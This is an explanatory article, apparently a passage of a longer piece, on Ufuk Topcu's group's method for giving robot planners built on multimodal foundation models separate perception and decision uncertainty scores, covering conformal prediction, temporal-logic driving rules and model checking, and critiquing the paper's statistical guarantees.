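# Ufuk Topcu and colleagues on measuring uncertainty in robot planning with multimodal foundation models

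## Why a robot planner's uncertainty is measured in two parts

A multimodal foundation model is a large pretrained neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "turn left at the stop sign", it can write a short numbered plan for a robot. Some of these plans are wrong, and on a road that can hurt someone. Ufuk Topcu, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, leads a group that tries to measure how much to trust a plan before the robot acts on it.

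In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Neel Bhatt, Yunhao Yang and colleagues proposed giving a robot planner two scores where earlier methods gave one. The perception score estimates how reliably the model has recognised the objects in the picture. The decision score estimates how likely the plan is to obey stated rules. The paper calls both "uncertainty scores", which is confusing because a higher value means more certainty. Bhatt and Yang are equal first authors, and their co-authors are Rohan Siva, Daniel Milan, Topcu and Zhangyang (Atlas) Wang. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Army Research Lab funded the work.

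### The planner and two ways it fails

The planner consists of two networks. A vision encoder turns the picture into a long list of numbers that summarises what is in it. A language generator then takes those numbers and the written task and produces the steps of the plan, one fragment of text at a time. Bhatt and colleagues' experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023 that joins a vision encoder called CLIP to a language generator called Vicuna.

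Two street scenes in the paper show how this can go wrong. In the first, shadow and an obstruction partly hide a pedestrian, so the encoder gets little visual information about them, and the generator may write a plan as if the road were clear. In the second, the picture is good and the model easily recognises the truck and the car, but the order refers to a traffic light that isn't there. The outcome then depends on how the generator handles the mismatch. It might correctly note that the light is missing, or it might write "wait for the light to turn green" and leave the robot standing there.

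Suppose a single overall confidence score were 0.4 for both scenes. The user would know that both plans are doubtful, but not what to do next. For the pedestrian in the shadow, the sensible remedy is to take another picture, from a different angle or a moment later, since retraining the generator would not make the pedestrian easier to see. At the second junction, another picture would still show no traffic light, so the user needs to withhold the plan or retrain the generator.

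Perception and decision problems can't always be cleanly separated. In slides for the 2025 MLSys conference, Bhatt and colleagues list lighting, occlusion and image artifacts under perception, and they list a mismatch between instruction and image or a failure to take in the safety rules under decision. But they also list "failure to capture critical image information" under decision. Presumably the encoder can capture information that the generator then fails to use, and a user would see much the same bad plan as if the encoder had missed it.

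Researchers at Zhejiang University have made the same criticism of single scores. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to give one confidence score for their description of an image and another for their reasoning about it. They measured expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Across thirteen benchmarks, the error of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fell from 0.421 to 0.098. The strongest competing method had already reached 0.167, so splitting the confidence score explains only part of the improvement.

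Asking the model for the numbers also has a drawback. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested the Zhejiang method and found that it lowered the average error but did not tie the stated confidence more closely to the model's own description and reasoning. The link was weakest for vision, so a model's separate confidence score for what it saw can have little to do with what it saw. This is a reason to build the scores from outside evidence, as Bhatt and colleagues set out to do.

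### Softmax confidence

Most neural networks attach a number between 0 and 1 to each possible output. The network gives every option a raw score, and the softmax function raises *e* to each raw score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. These results look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right. For example, if the raw scores for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "signpost" are 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling every raw score for every picture doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the network is right exactly as often as before, but its confidence in "pedestrian" rises to 0.87.

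Training could in principle make a model's confidence match its accuracy, and at one time it more or less did. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) noted that researchers in 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on simple two-way classification, and were surprised that the more accurate networks of 2017 were not. Confidence expressed in words is no more reliable. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models gave almost 100% confidence to objects they had hallucinated.

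### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an unreliable confidence score into a statement with a known error rate. It works with any model and needs only a calibration set: examples with known answers that the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give the standard procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

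Run the model on each of the *n* calibration examples and write down a nonconformity score, which is one minus the confidence that the model gave to the true answer. A score near 0 means that the model favoured the truth, and a score near 1 means that it was badly wrong. Then choose a tolerable error rate ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it *q*. For a new picture, whose answer nobody knows yet, keep every label with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. The labels that survive make up the prediction set, and the guarantee is

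P(true answer in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

With 99 calibration scores and ε = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a confidence of 0.3 or more. If the model gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.35 and "signpost" 0.10, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

The guarantee holds because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling among the first 90, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, but a bad model produces sets too large to be useful.

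The rate is an average over all cases, though. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the truth for A and never for B, the overall rate is still 90%. If group B were pedestrians in deep shadow, the robot would miss every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. The rate also depends on which examples are drawn for calibration. For a target of 90%, it is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 calibration examples. With 99, it varies more, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

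The counting argument holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, an assumption Bhatt and colleagues state explicitly. It matters in their work because they calibrated the driving planner on pictures from Carla, a driving simulator, and then tested it on real streets.

### Rules, chains of states and a program that checks them

A person can look at a picture and say whether it contains a pedestrian. Whether a plan is acceptable depends on what one demands of it, so Bhatt and colleagues wrote their demands down as ten driving rules in temporal logic. This is a notation for statements about sequences of events. To the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if", it adds □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ○ for "in the next step". One of the rules is

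□(pedestrian → wait),

or in English: at every step, if there is a pedestrian, wait. A robot that never moved would satisfy it perfectly. Hence a further rule, ◇¬wait, under which the robot must at some point stop waiting. The "next" operator appears in a rule about green lights, □(green light ∧ ¬pedestrian → ○¬wait): whenever the light is green and no pedestrian is present, the robot must not be waiting one step later.

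An English plan can't be tested against such a formula directly, so a program first converts it into a Kripke structure, a set of states connected by arrows, with each state labeled with what is true there. For these plans, the states form a single chain. In the paper's worked example, the camera image shows a car and a truck, the instruction is to turn left, and the model writes three steps: wait at the red light, wait for opposite cars, turn left at the green light. The starting state is labeled "car" based on the image, but the truck gets no label because the rules' vocabulary has no word for it. The next three states represent the steps and are labeled {wait, red light}, {wait, car} and {turn left, green light}. An empty final state marks the end of the task.

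A model checker determines whether any path through the structure breaks a given rule. The paper uses NuSMV, which reports true or false and, if the result is false, prints a sequence of states that breaks the rule. In one example, the rule is that the robot must wait in the step after a car or pedestrian appears. In the sequence that breaks it, a pedestrian appears in the second state and the robot turns left in the third.

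Unlike a confidence figure, this verdict is exact, but only about the labels. If the model misses the pedestrian in the shadow altogether, no state carries the label "pedestrian", so the pedestrian rule has nothing to apply to and a plan to drive straight on passes the check. More rules would not help. The best argument for measuring perception separately seems to be that a plan can pass a sound check even when the model has misperceived the street.

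### Two earlier systems

Most of the approach comes from two earlier systems, each of which handled roughly half of the problem. The models underlying both systems are now outdated.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, introduced KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes several next steps, and the system presents them to the model as a multiple-choice question so that their confidence scores are comparable. Putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scores 0.44, the metal bowl 0.41, and two options involving waste bins 0.08 and 0.03. Calibration has set the threshold at 0.21. Both bowl options exceed it, so the robot asks which bowl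 the person means. If only one option had exceeded the threshold, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

In a real office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases, compared with 81% for a simpler way of building the sets, tuned to the same success rate. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the person answers correctly, that the robot can execute the chosen plan, and that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. If the robot mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one, KnowNo cannot detect the error. Ren and colleagues named this as the main limitation and left uncertainty about perception to future work.

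In *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024) asked GPT-4 for the steps of crossing a road at a traffic light and for what must be true before and after each step. An algorithm used the answers to build a controller, a small state machine with explicit conditions for moving between states. A model checker could then confirm, before the controller was used, that it would never cross unless the light was green, provided that it read the light correctly.

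For that reading they used an object detector and sorted its confidence scores into three categories. Scores above 0.45 counted as true, scores below 0.2 as false, and anything in between as "uncertain". When the result was uncertain, the controller stayed in its current state and took no action. In one sequence of street images, the detector mistook a red light for a green one with a confidence of 0.4, and a system without the middle category might have crossed.

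The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of verdicts grows. On a set of driving images, the verdicts outside the middle band were right at least 97.5% of the time. By the paper's theorem, the chance that *N* such verdicts are all right is at least 0.975 to the power *N*, which is 88% for the five verdicts in the road-crossing example. By the 28th verdict the bound is below one half, although the true chance may be much higher. Like conformal prediction, the guarantee depends on the test images resembling the ones used to set the thresholds. The camera was fixed, and the authors suggested that a later system might look around for what it needs. Bhatt and colleagues took up that idea by having the robot take a new picture whenever the perception score is low.

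### What the measurements are for

In *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (2026), a profile published by Topcu's own Oden Institute, Topcu objects to the usual practice of certifying a machine once, at the start of its life, because this fails for systems that learn and change after they go into service. Topcu's larger programme is to replace it with "dynamic certification", which repeatedly reassesses what people currently know about a system's behaviour, "under what conditions, and with what confidence". Topcu now leads a US Department of Defense project on the idea, with partners at five other universities.

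Bakirtzis, Carr, Topcu and colleagues had already defined dynamic certification, in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), as the repeated revision of the pairs of use and context in which a system may operate. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the process as one that "terminates yet starts again". The 2022 paper models it on how the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, first for narrow uses under close watch and then for wider use as evidence comes in. Its example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless link, and might land on a delivery robot below. Because concrete and steel block the signal in cities, a regulator might permit the drone in suburbs, where the signal is good, but not yet in cities.

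Two separate scores would fit fairly easily into dynamic certification, with the calibration set fixing the conditions and the scores supplying the confidence. Bakirtzis and colleagues list a perception module's error rate among the quantities that a designer might set and adjust in a formal model of the system, and a single overall confidence figure could not provide that rate. However, dynamic certification was a proposal in 2022, worked through on a simplified scenario, and how a regulator would use such scores is an open question.

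Topcu also co-wrote a broader argument for using logical rules in AI. In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) argued for combining neural networks with explicit knowledge such as logic, equations and graphs of facts, on the grounds that ever larger models cost too much money and use too much energy. The title is combative, but the essay concludes that the two approaches are complementary. Its most striking example comes from off-road driving, where a model with physical conservation laws built in matched the best existing predictions of a vehicle's motion with 1% of the training data and 96.9% fewer parameters. The essay's doubts that large models learn to reason at all are less convincing, because they rest on tests of models from 2024 and earlier, and later models have made that evidence outdated.

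Plans are worth checking against rules however well a model reasons. Someone still has to say what the robot must never do, and a model checker can then test thousands of plans without a person reading each one. Velasquez and colleagues also suggest ranking a model's answers by how many rules they satisfy and using the ranking as a training signal.

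## Scoring how reliably the model recognises what it sees

CLIP, the planner's vision encoder, turns a picture into numbers that don't name any objects. Bhatt and colleagues therefore added a projection head, a small network that converts these numbers into a softmax confidence for each object class, such as car, pedestrian or stop sign. The perception score depends only on these confidences, so the language generator doesn't affect it.

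### How the score is calculated

The calibration data are 542 labelled images from the Carla simulator, which contain about 3,000 objects. For each object, Bhatt and colleagues recorded the nonconformity score, 1 minus the confidence in the true class. For a new object, the method takes the second-highest confidence and computes

c* = 1 − (second-highest confidence).

The perception score u_p is the share of calibration scores that lie below c*. (The paper fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and writes this share as the area under the curve from 0 to c*.)

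Suppose the model gives an object 0.62 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.08 for "signpost". Then c* is 0.70. If 2,700 of the 3,000 calibration scores are below 0.70, the perception score is 0.90.

The formula doesn't use the top confidence, 0.62, because Bhatt and colleagues reverse the usual order of conformal prediction. Normally the user chooses an error rate, and the procedure returns a set of labels whose size the user doesn't control. Here they require the set to contain only the top class, then find the error rate that goes with it. A cutoff c* includes every class with a confidence above 1 − c*. At 0.70, the set includes "pedestrian" and just excludes "cyclist". A higher cutoff would include "cyclist" too. Fewer calibration scores would lie below a lower cutoff, so the score would drop for no benefit. The runner-up's confidence therefore determines the highest cutoff that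 still leaves a single label.

Bhatt and colleagues then reason that the object is a pedestrian with at least 90% probability, because conformal sets built with this cutoff contain the truth 90% of the time and this set contains only "pedestrian". Their slides present the score to users this way, pairing a confidence threshold of 0.32 with the words "at least 80% probability of being correct".

### An error rate chosen after the fact

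The last step of that argument doesn't follow. The conformal guarantee applies to an error rate ε that the user fixes before looking at the new picture, and here the picture determines ε. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, point out that the guarantees are "no longer valid" when the error rate depends on the data.

Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain the problem in terms of betting. Before seeing any data, one could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% set will contain the truth. After seeing the set, one might want to withdraw the offer. An empty set is certainly wrong and a set that lists every possible label is certainly right, so the 95% is only an average over many uses.

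A weaker guarantee does survive. Suppose the robot accepts an object whenever its perception score is at least *t*, and suppose the top class is wrong. The true class is then the runner-up or something lower, so its confidence is at most the second-highest, and its nonconformity score is at least c*. Because the robot accepted the object, at least a share *t* of the calibration scores lie below c*. The true class's score therefore ranks among the worst 1 − *t*. For an object from the same source as the calibration objects, this happens with a probability of at most about 1 − *t*. Hence

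P(accepted and misrecognised) ≤ about 1 − *t*.

*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) gives the same bound for a level of 99%. The word "about" is needed because the exact version of conformal prediction adds one infinitely bad score to the calibration set (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*). With 3,000 calibration scores, the extra score changes the bound by less than 0.04 percentage points.

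The bound is less useful when the robot rejects many objects, because it limits errors as a share of all objects, including the rejected ones. Bhatt and colleagues used *t* = 0.7 in their main experiments, which means that out of 1,000 objects, at most about 300 would be both accepted and wrong. If the robot accepts all 1,000, at least 70% of its labels are right. If it accepts only 500, as many as 300 of those labels, or 60%, could be wrong. If it accepts 300 or fewer, all of them could be wrong and still satisfy the bound.

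This is more than a remote worst case. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the error rate for problems with two classes and a fixed ε, when a system accepts only sets with exactly one label. The rate is

(ε − P(empty set)) / P(set with one label).

With ε = 0.3, no empty sets and half the sets containing one label, the error rate among single-label sets is 0.6, because a set with both labels can't be wrong and so all the errors fall on the single labels. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also found that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate, so the mistake is easy to make.

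The score may still work well in practice. In Carla tests with a fine-tuned model, Bhatt and colleagues found that the planner classified objects with an accuracy of 0.632 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.842 at 0.7 and 0.947 at 0.9, in each case above the threshold. But the test was probably small. The figures are exactly what 12, 16 and 18 correct answers out of 19 would give, and a planner with a true accuracy of 0.7 could plausibly get 16 out of 19 right.

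Statisticians have looked for guarantees that hold when the error rate depends on the data. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's own method lets users choose the error rate after studying the calibration set, but it produces somewhat larger prediction sets and doesn't cover an error rate that depends on the new image. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) is closer to what the perception score needs, because it also fixes the size of the set first and lets the error rate follow. Instead of ranking the scores, it divides the new object's score by the average of all the scores, including the new one. This ratio averages 1, so it can reach 10 in at most one case in ten. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value. As *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, e-values allow guarantees for error rates chosen after seeing the data, which standard conformal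 prediction lacks.

Gauthier and colleagues' main guarantee is approximate and concerns the average error rate. If half of all scenes gave a rate of 0.15 and the other half 0.25, the guarantee would be about 80% accuracy overall, with none for either half separately. As Sarkar and Kuchibhotla note, no method of this kind can give a guarantee for each particular image without strong assumptions about the data. The perception score can be a sensible way to rank images from doubtful to clear, but conformal prediction cannot guarantee at least an 80% chance that the model has correctly identified the particular object in front of the camera.

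### When every class looks unlikely

Because the formula ignores the top confidence, an object that the model can't identify may get a high score. Suppose there are ten classes and each gets a confidence of about 0.1. The runner-up has 0.1, so c* is 0.9. Nearly all calibration scores are likely to lie below that, which puts the perception score close to 1. Now suppose the model gives 0.55 to "pedestrian" and 0.44 to "cyclist". Then c* is only 0.56 and the score is lower, although the model has narrowed the object down to two classes. If the threshold were between the two scores, the robot would look again at the probable pedestrian but drive past the object it couldn't identify.

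The scale also has a minimum. Confidences add up to 1, so the runner-up's confidence cannot exceed 0.5 and c* cannot fall below 0.5. If 80% of the calibration scores were below 0.5, every object would score at least 0.80, and a threshold of 0.7 would reject nothing.

Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, who developed conformal prediction, dealt with the unknown object by reporting two numbers, both based on a p-value for each class. A class's p-value is the share of examples that fit at least as badly as the new object would if it belonged to that class. Gammerman and Vovk define *confidence* as 1 minus the second-largest p-value, and *credibility* as the largest p-value. The perception score u_p is essentially their confidence, because the second-largest p-value is the share of calibration scores at or above c*, and u_p is 1 minus that share. Bhatt and colleagues have no counterpart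 to credibility.

A low credibility would flag the object with ten equal confidences. Its best class has a nonconformity score of 0.9, so its credibility is close to zero if very few calibration objects scored 0.9 or higher. Gammerman and Vovk give a real example from a set of handwritten digits, in which an image of a 6 fitted none of the ten classes well. The largest p-value was 1.43%, for the digit 4, and the second largest was 1.07%, so the program wrongly predicted a 4 with 98.93% confidence and 1.43% credibility.

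A label can be correct even when its credibility is low. Shafer and Vovk classified an iris whose sepal was longer than any other in their sample, and with one nonconformity measure they got 96% confidence and 8% credibility. The label was correct, and the low credibility was a warning that the flower was unusual. They recommend reporting credibility because such warnings help avoid overconfidence.

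Accepting an object when its perception score is at least 0.7 amounts to building an ordinary conformal set with ε = 0.3 and accepting the object whenever the runner-up class is not in the set, even if the set is empty because no class fits. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues reject both empty sets, which they class as "novelty", and sets with two labels, which they class as "ambiguity", whereas the perception threshold rejects only the latter.

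The fix would take little computation, since credibility needs only one more look-up in the same list of calibration scores. It would still miss some errors, because a network that confidently labels a deer as a pedestrian would score well on both numbers.

### One object or all of them

Bhatt and colleagues define the perception score as a lower bound on the probability of correctly identifying "all objects in the image". However, their derivation deals with a single object of interest and has no step that combines several objects into a score for the whole image. In the experiments, they score each detected object separately. The definition in the slides omits the word "all".

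The difference is large on a busy street. Suppose a picture shows five objects and each label really does have an error rate of at most 0.05. The chance of at least one error could be as high as 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the guarantee for the whole picture is only 0.75. To guarantee 0.7 for all five, the robot would need 0.94 for each. Five objects is typical, since the Carla calibration images contain between five and six on average. An object that the detector misses gets no score, however important it is.

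Keeping only the worst nonconformity score from each calibration image would match the definition better. With ε fixed in advance, the usual ranking argument would then apply to whole images, and the prediction sets would contain the true label of every detected object in an image at the chosen rate. The sets would be larger, and the calibration set would shrink from about 3,000 scores to 542. But the 3,000 scores were never fully independent, because objects in the same image share lighting and viewpoint.

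### From the simulator to the street

Even the weaker bound assumes that objects on real streets come from the same distribution as those in Carla. Bhatt and colleagues say they "empirically demonstrate" that the two sets of images are identically distributed. Their evidence is a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the confidences from each set and plots them against each other. If the two distributions match, the points lie on the diagonal, and in the paper they lie close to it.

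The plot includes only the objects that CLIP classified correctly. Suppose CLIP classified 95% of objects correctly in the simulator and 60% on the street, and its confidence in correct answers had the same distribution in both. The points would lie exactly on the diagonal even though the calibration was badly wrong, because the plot leaves out the additional errors on the street, which the score is supposed to flag.

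Bhatt and colleagues claim more similarity between simulated and real pictures than they need. Even if the pictures look different, the bound holds as long as the nonconformity scores, taken over right and wrong predictions together, have the same distribution. Testing this would take a few hundred labelled objects from real streets, and the same labels could be used to recalibrate the score. Without such a test, the bound is best read as applying only to the Carla simulator.

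### Successive frames

A moving robot also sees the same street in one frame after another, so its errors tend to occur in consecutive frames. A separate bound for each object gives little assurance about a whole drive. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, addressed this problem for agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings, choosing at each step whether to stop or which neighbouring viewpoint to move to. The usual shortcut pools the steps of all routes into one calibration set, as if the steps were unrelated.

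Feliren and colleagues instead treated each whole route as one calibration example. At each step of a route, they computed the nonconformity score of the correct action and divided it by 2 minus the model's top confidence, which admits more actions at steps where the model is unsure. They kept only the largest result from each route and ranked these in the usual way, with the error rate fixed in advance. If new routes resemble the calibration routes, the prediction sets contain the correct action at *every* step of a route with at least the chosen probability, however strongly the steps depend on one another.

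Feliren and colleagues tested four navigation models in buildings that the models had not seen in training. One model, DUET, was tested on a standard set of routes with a coverage target of 90%. Pooled calibration produced sets of actions that included the correct one at 85.4% of steps. The new method raised this to 96.5%, but its sets averaged 6.7 actions instead of 2.6. Large sets can still be useful as a signal to ask for help. In a simulation, DUET completed 71.2% of routes unaided and 91.1% when it could ask for the right action. It asked whenever its set had more than eight actions, for an ask rate of 32.3%. The simulated helper was never wrong, and the researchers chose the limit of eight after seeing the test results.

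Calibration and test conditions still need to be similar when whole routes are treated as units. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes at random from the same pool 300 times, average coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in unfamiliar ones, coverage fell below the target in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The difference between Carla and a real street is probably bigger than the difference between those two sets of real buildings.

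## Scoring whether a plan obeys the rules

The decision score estimates how likely a written plan is to satisfy every rule in a given set. A robot can recognise every object at a junction and still break a rule by turning left in front of an oncoming car. Bhatt and colleagues compute the score with a method they call formal-methods-driven prediction (FMDP), which uses a model checker instead of a person to determine which calibration plans obey the rules.

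### From a plan to a verdict

The model receives an image, a task such as "turn left at the traffic light" and seven worked examples. The examples show it how to write short numbered steps with a small vocabulary, because an unexpected synonym for "pedestrian" could make a plan fail the check even if it obeys the rules. After writing its plan, the model must answer Y or N to whether the plan satisfies the rules. The confidence *c* is the softmax value of "Y". In the paper's sample prompt, this question mentions only two rules (yield to pedestrians, and don't move forward or turn left at a red light), although the model checker tests ten. The model may therefore be judging its plan by an easier test than the checker uses.

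The ten rules cover traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians and other cars. Three of them are:

- □(red light → ¬move forward): never move forward at a red light.
- □(opposite car → ¬turn left): never turn left while a car is coming the other way.
- □(¬stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light → move forward): where there is neither a stop sign nor a traffic light, move forward.

The rules don't require the robot to do what it was told. In one of the seven worked examples, the order is to turn left but the plan ends in "move forward", and the rules allow this.

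A short program turns the plan into the chain of states that NuSMV checks, labelling each state with the rule terms that appear in the matching phrase. The chain ends in an empty state that repeats forever. In the paper's "turn left" example, the label "red light" appears only alongside "wait", so the plan obeys the red-light rules. If the model had written "turn left at the red light", one state would carry both labels, and the plan would break the rule □(red light → ¬turn left).

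If the published algorithm and rules are read literally, no plan could pass all ten rules. The empty state contains no stop sign or traffic light, so the robot should be moving forward there, but the state contains no action. It also breaks the rule that the robot must always be waiting, moving forward or turning. Bhatt and colleagues report that many plans did pass, so their software presumably treats the chain differently. For example, the NuSMV code in their appendix gives the robot one of four actions at every moment.

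### Why the checking happens beforehand

Model checking time grows linearly with the number of states and exponentially with the number of propositions, the basic statements that can be true or false. The ten rules use eleven propositions, which allow 2,048 combinations, and thirty would allow more than a billion. Bhatt and colleagues therefore run the checker before the robot sets out, on 400 calibration plans based on images from the Carla simulator. During planning, the robot only compares the new plan's confidence with the stored results, which takes the same short time however many rules there are.

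For a rule set this small, saving computation time is a weak reason to estimate whether a plan complies. In *RepV*, a later project by the same group, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) found that NuSMV needed less than 0.1 seconds to check a plan against one rule, so even ten checks would take under a second. A robot could check each new plan directly and get an exact verdict on the plan's labels instead of a probability. The estimate is more useful when there are many propositions, or when nobody has translated the rules into logic.

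### Passing plans only

Bhatt and colleagues take the calibration plans that passed and record 1 − *c* for each, where *c* is the plan's confidence. The decision score u_d of a new plan is the share of these values below the new plan's *c*. Suppose 200 of the 400 calibration plans passed, and a new plan has a confidence of 0.8. If 150 of the 200 recorded values are below 0.8, the decision score is 0.75. Bhatt and colleagues discard any new plan with *c* under 0.5.

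Comparing one plan's confidence with other plans' lack of confidence is the perception formula applied to two classes, Y and N. If "Y" has a confidence of 0.8, "N" has about 0.2, so one minus the runner-up's confidence is also about 0.8. The cutoff at 0.5 ensures that "Y" is the top answer.

The calibration sets differ, though. The perception set includes every object and records a value that depends on the confidence in the object's true class. An equivalent set for plans would include those that failed and record one minus the confidence in "N" for them, which is about *c*. Bhatt and colleagues leave the failing plans out, so the decision score describes how confident the model tends to be about plans that comply, not how often a plan with a given confidence complies.

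Suppose 30 of 100 plans comply, and the model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whether or not a plan complies. Among the 30 that comply, about 90% have 1 − *c* below 0.9, so a new plan with a confidence of 0.9 gets a decision score of 0.9. But its chance of complying is 0.3, because confidence is unrelated to compliance in this example. The score would still be 0.9 if only 3 plans in 100 complied. In Bhatt and colleagues' slides, a decision score of 0.7 means "at least 70% probability that the plan satisfies the specifications", but that doesn't follow from the calculation.

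An overconfident model would do more damage. Suppose it gives every plan a confidence of 0.95, but only 30% of the plans comply. Every recorded value is 0.05, so every new plan gets a decision score of 1. The robot would carry out all of them, and 70% would break a rule. With 100 calibration plans, putting the failing ones back would add 70 values of 0.95 to the 30 values of 0.05, and every new plan would score 0.3. It would also restore the weaker bound that holds for perception. At a threshold of *t*, the chance that a plan both breaks a rule and is accepted would be at most about 1 − *t*.

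In *Conformal Alignment*, the statisticians Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) had already published a method that counts the failures. It is meant to pick out a model's trustworthy outputs, such as radiology reports that a doctor could use without rewriting. They warn that the coverage of prediction sets "does not carry over to the selected units". For each new output, they count the failing calibration cases that scored at least as high, add one, and divide by the number of calibration cases plus one. With the 100 evenly spread plans above, about 7 of the 70 failing plans have a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a new plan at 0.9 gets (7 + 1)/101, or about 0.08.

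Suppose the robot has 100 new plans and must keep bad plans to at most 10% of those it approves. About ten will have a confidence of 0.9 or more, and the calculation predicts that about eight of those will be bad. Lower cutoffs don't help, so the method would normally approve nothing, which is sensible when the confidence is uninformative. The guarantee is weaker when the robot judges one plan at a time. It limits only the chance that a plan is both approved and bad, and a single plan with a confidence of 0.9 would be approved.

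The decision score is supposed to estimate the probability that a plan satisfies *every* rule, but the paper's formula for the calibration set admits any plan that satisfies at least one. Almost any plan would qualify, because one of the rules is that the robot must eventually stop waiting. The formula may be a misprint, since the paper's fine-tuning procedure requires plans to satisfy every rule.

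The experiments offer the best reply to these objections. For each of the three planners that Bhatt and colleagues measured both ways, the average decision score was within one percentage point of the share of rule-abiding plans. With the evenly spread confidences above, plans that pass the 0.5 cutoff would average about 0.75 when only 30% comply, so the real model's scores were evidently much closer to the actual compliance rate. But a matching average doesn't show that the score is right for individual plans. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day will match the average in a place where it rains on 30% of days. A small test provides stronger evidence, because all the rule-breaking plans in it scored below the chosen threshold. The score may separate good plans from bad ones in practice, but the derivation doesn't explain why it should.

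### Errors that cross from perception to decision

The decision score depends on perception in two ways. First, the list of detected objects supplies the labels for the chain's starting state, so a missed object can change the verdict on a calibration plan. Second, the model answers Y or N from the same image features it used to write the plan. If those features don't capture a pedestrian, they give the model no basis for rejecting a plan that ignores the pedestrian.

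The language generator can also misread something that the vision encoder got right. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B, a close relative of the model in Bhatt and colleagues' planner. They asked the model about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When an answer was wrong, they examined the numbers representing the object inside the language generator and worked out which words those numbers corresponded to most strongly. If the model had called a red traffic light green, for example, they could see whether "red" still ranked above the other colours.

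They estimated that the information needed for the right answer was present in 84.4% of the errors. Their method can make mistakes, so they also tested how it responded when they added noise to the object, and derived a lower bound of 77.5%. For a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the estimate was 70.0% and the lower bound 61.0%. They then made the model pay more attention to the relevant part of the picture, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where they had found the information and 12% of the others. The study doesn't cover whether a model notices an object at all, so it is less relevant to the pedestrian in the shadow.

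Suppose the planner makes such an error with a red light. The encoder represents the light correctly, so the perception score is high, but the generator writes "The traffic light is green. Move forward." When prompted to judge whether this plan obeys the rules, the model still treats the light as green and confidently answers Y, so the decision score may also be high. The model checker finds no breach of the red-light rule either, because the starting state is labelled "red light" and the next ones "green light" and "move forward", as if the light had changed. The robot can therefore drive through a red light even when both scores are high and the plan passes the model checker.

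Two other papers support the idea that models often encode visual details without using them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 images for which one model's answers hardly changed when the picture was altered. In each of six models, a simple classifier using only the vision encoder's output could tell altered images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, although the models' answers rarely changed. Because the images were chosen for this kind of failure, the result doesn't show how common it is. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks and could read the relevant evidence from the middle layers of the generator, but that evidence had little effect on the answer until the final layers.

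The two scores can still help in choosing a remedy. A generator that fails to use good visual information or plans badly needs retraining, and a new photograph would fix neither problem. But a high perception score is evidence only about the encoder, and doesn't show that the planner as a whole has interpreted the scene correctly.

### RepV and the missing base rate

RepV, the later project by the same group, accounts for how often the judgements it relies on are wrong. Yang and colleagues wanted to check plans against rules in ordinary English, so that users wouldn't need to write formulas. A planner, GPT-4.1-mini, writes a short Python program from commands such as `stop()` and `pedestrian_observed()`. A second model, o1-mini, which they call the interpreter, reads the program and a rule, judges whether the program complies, and explains its judgement. RepV then estimates whether the interpreter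 is right.

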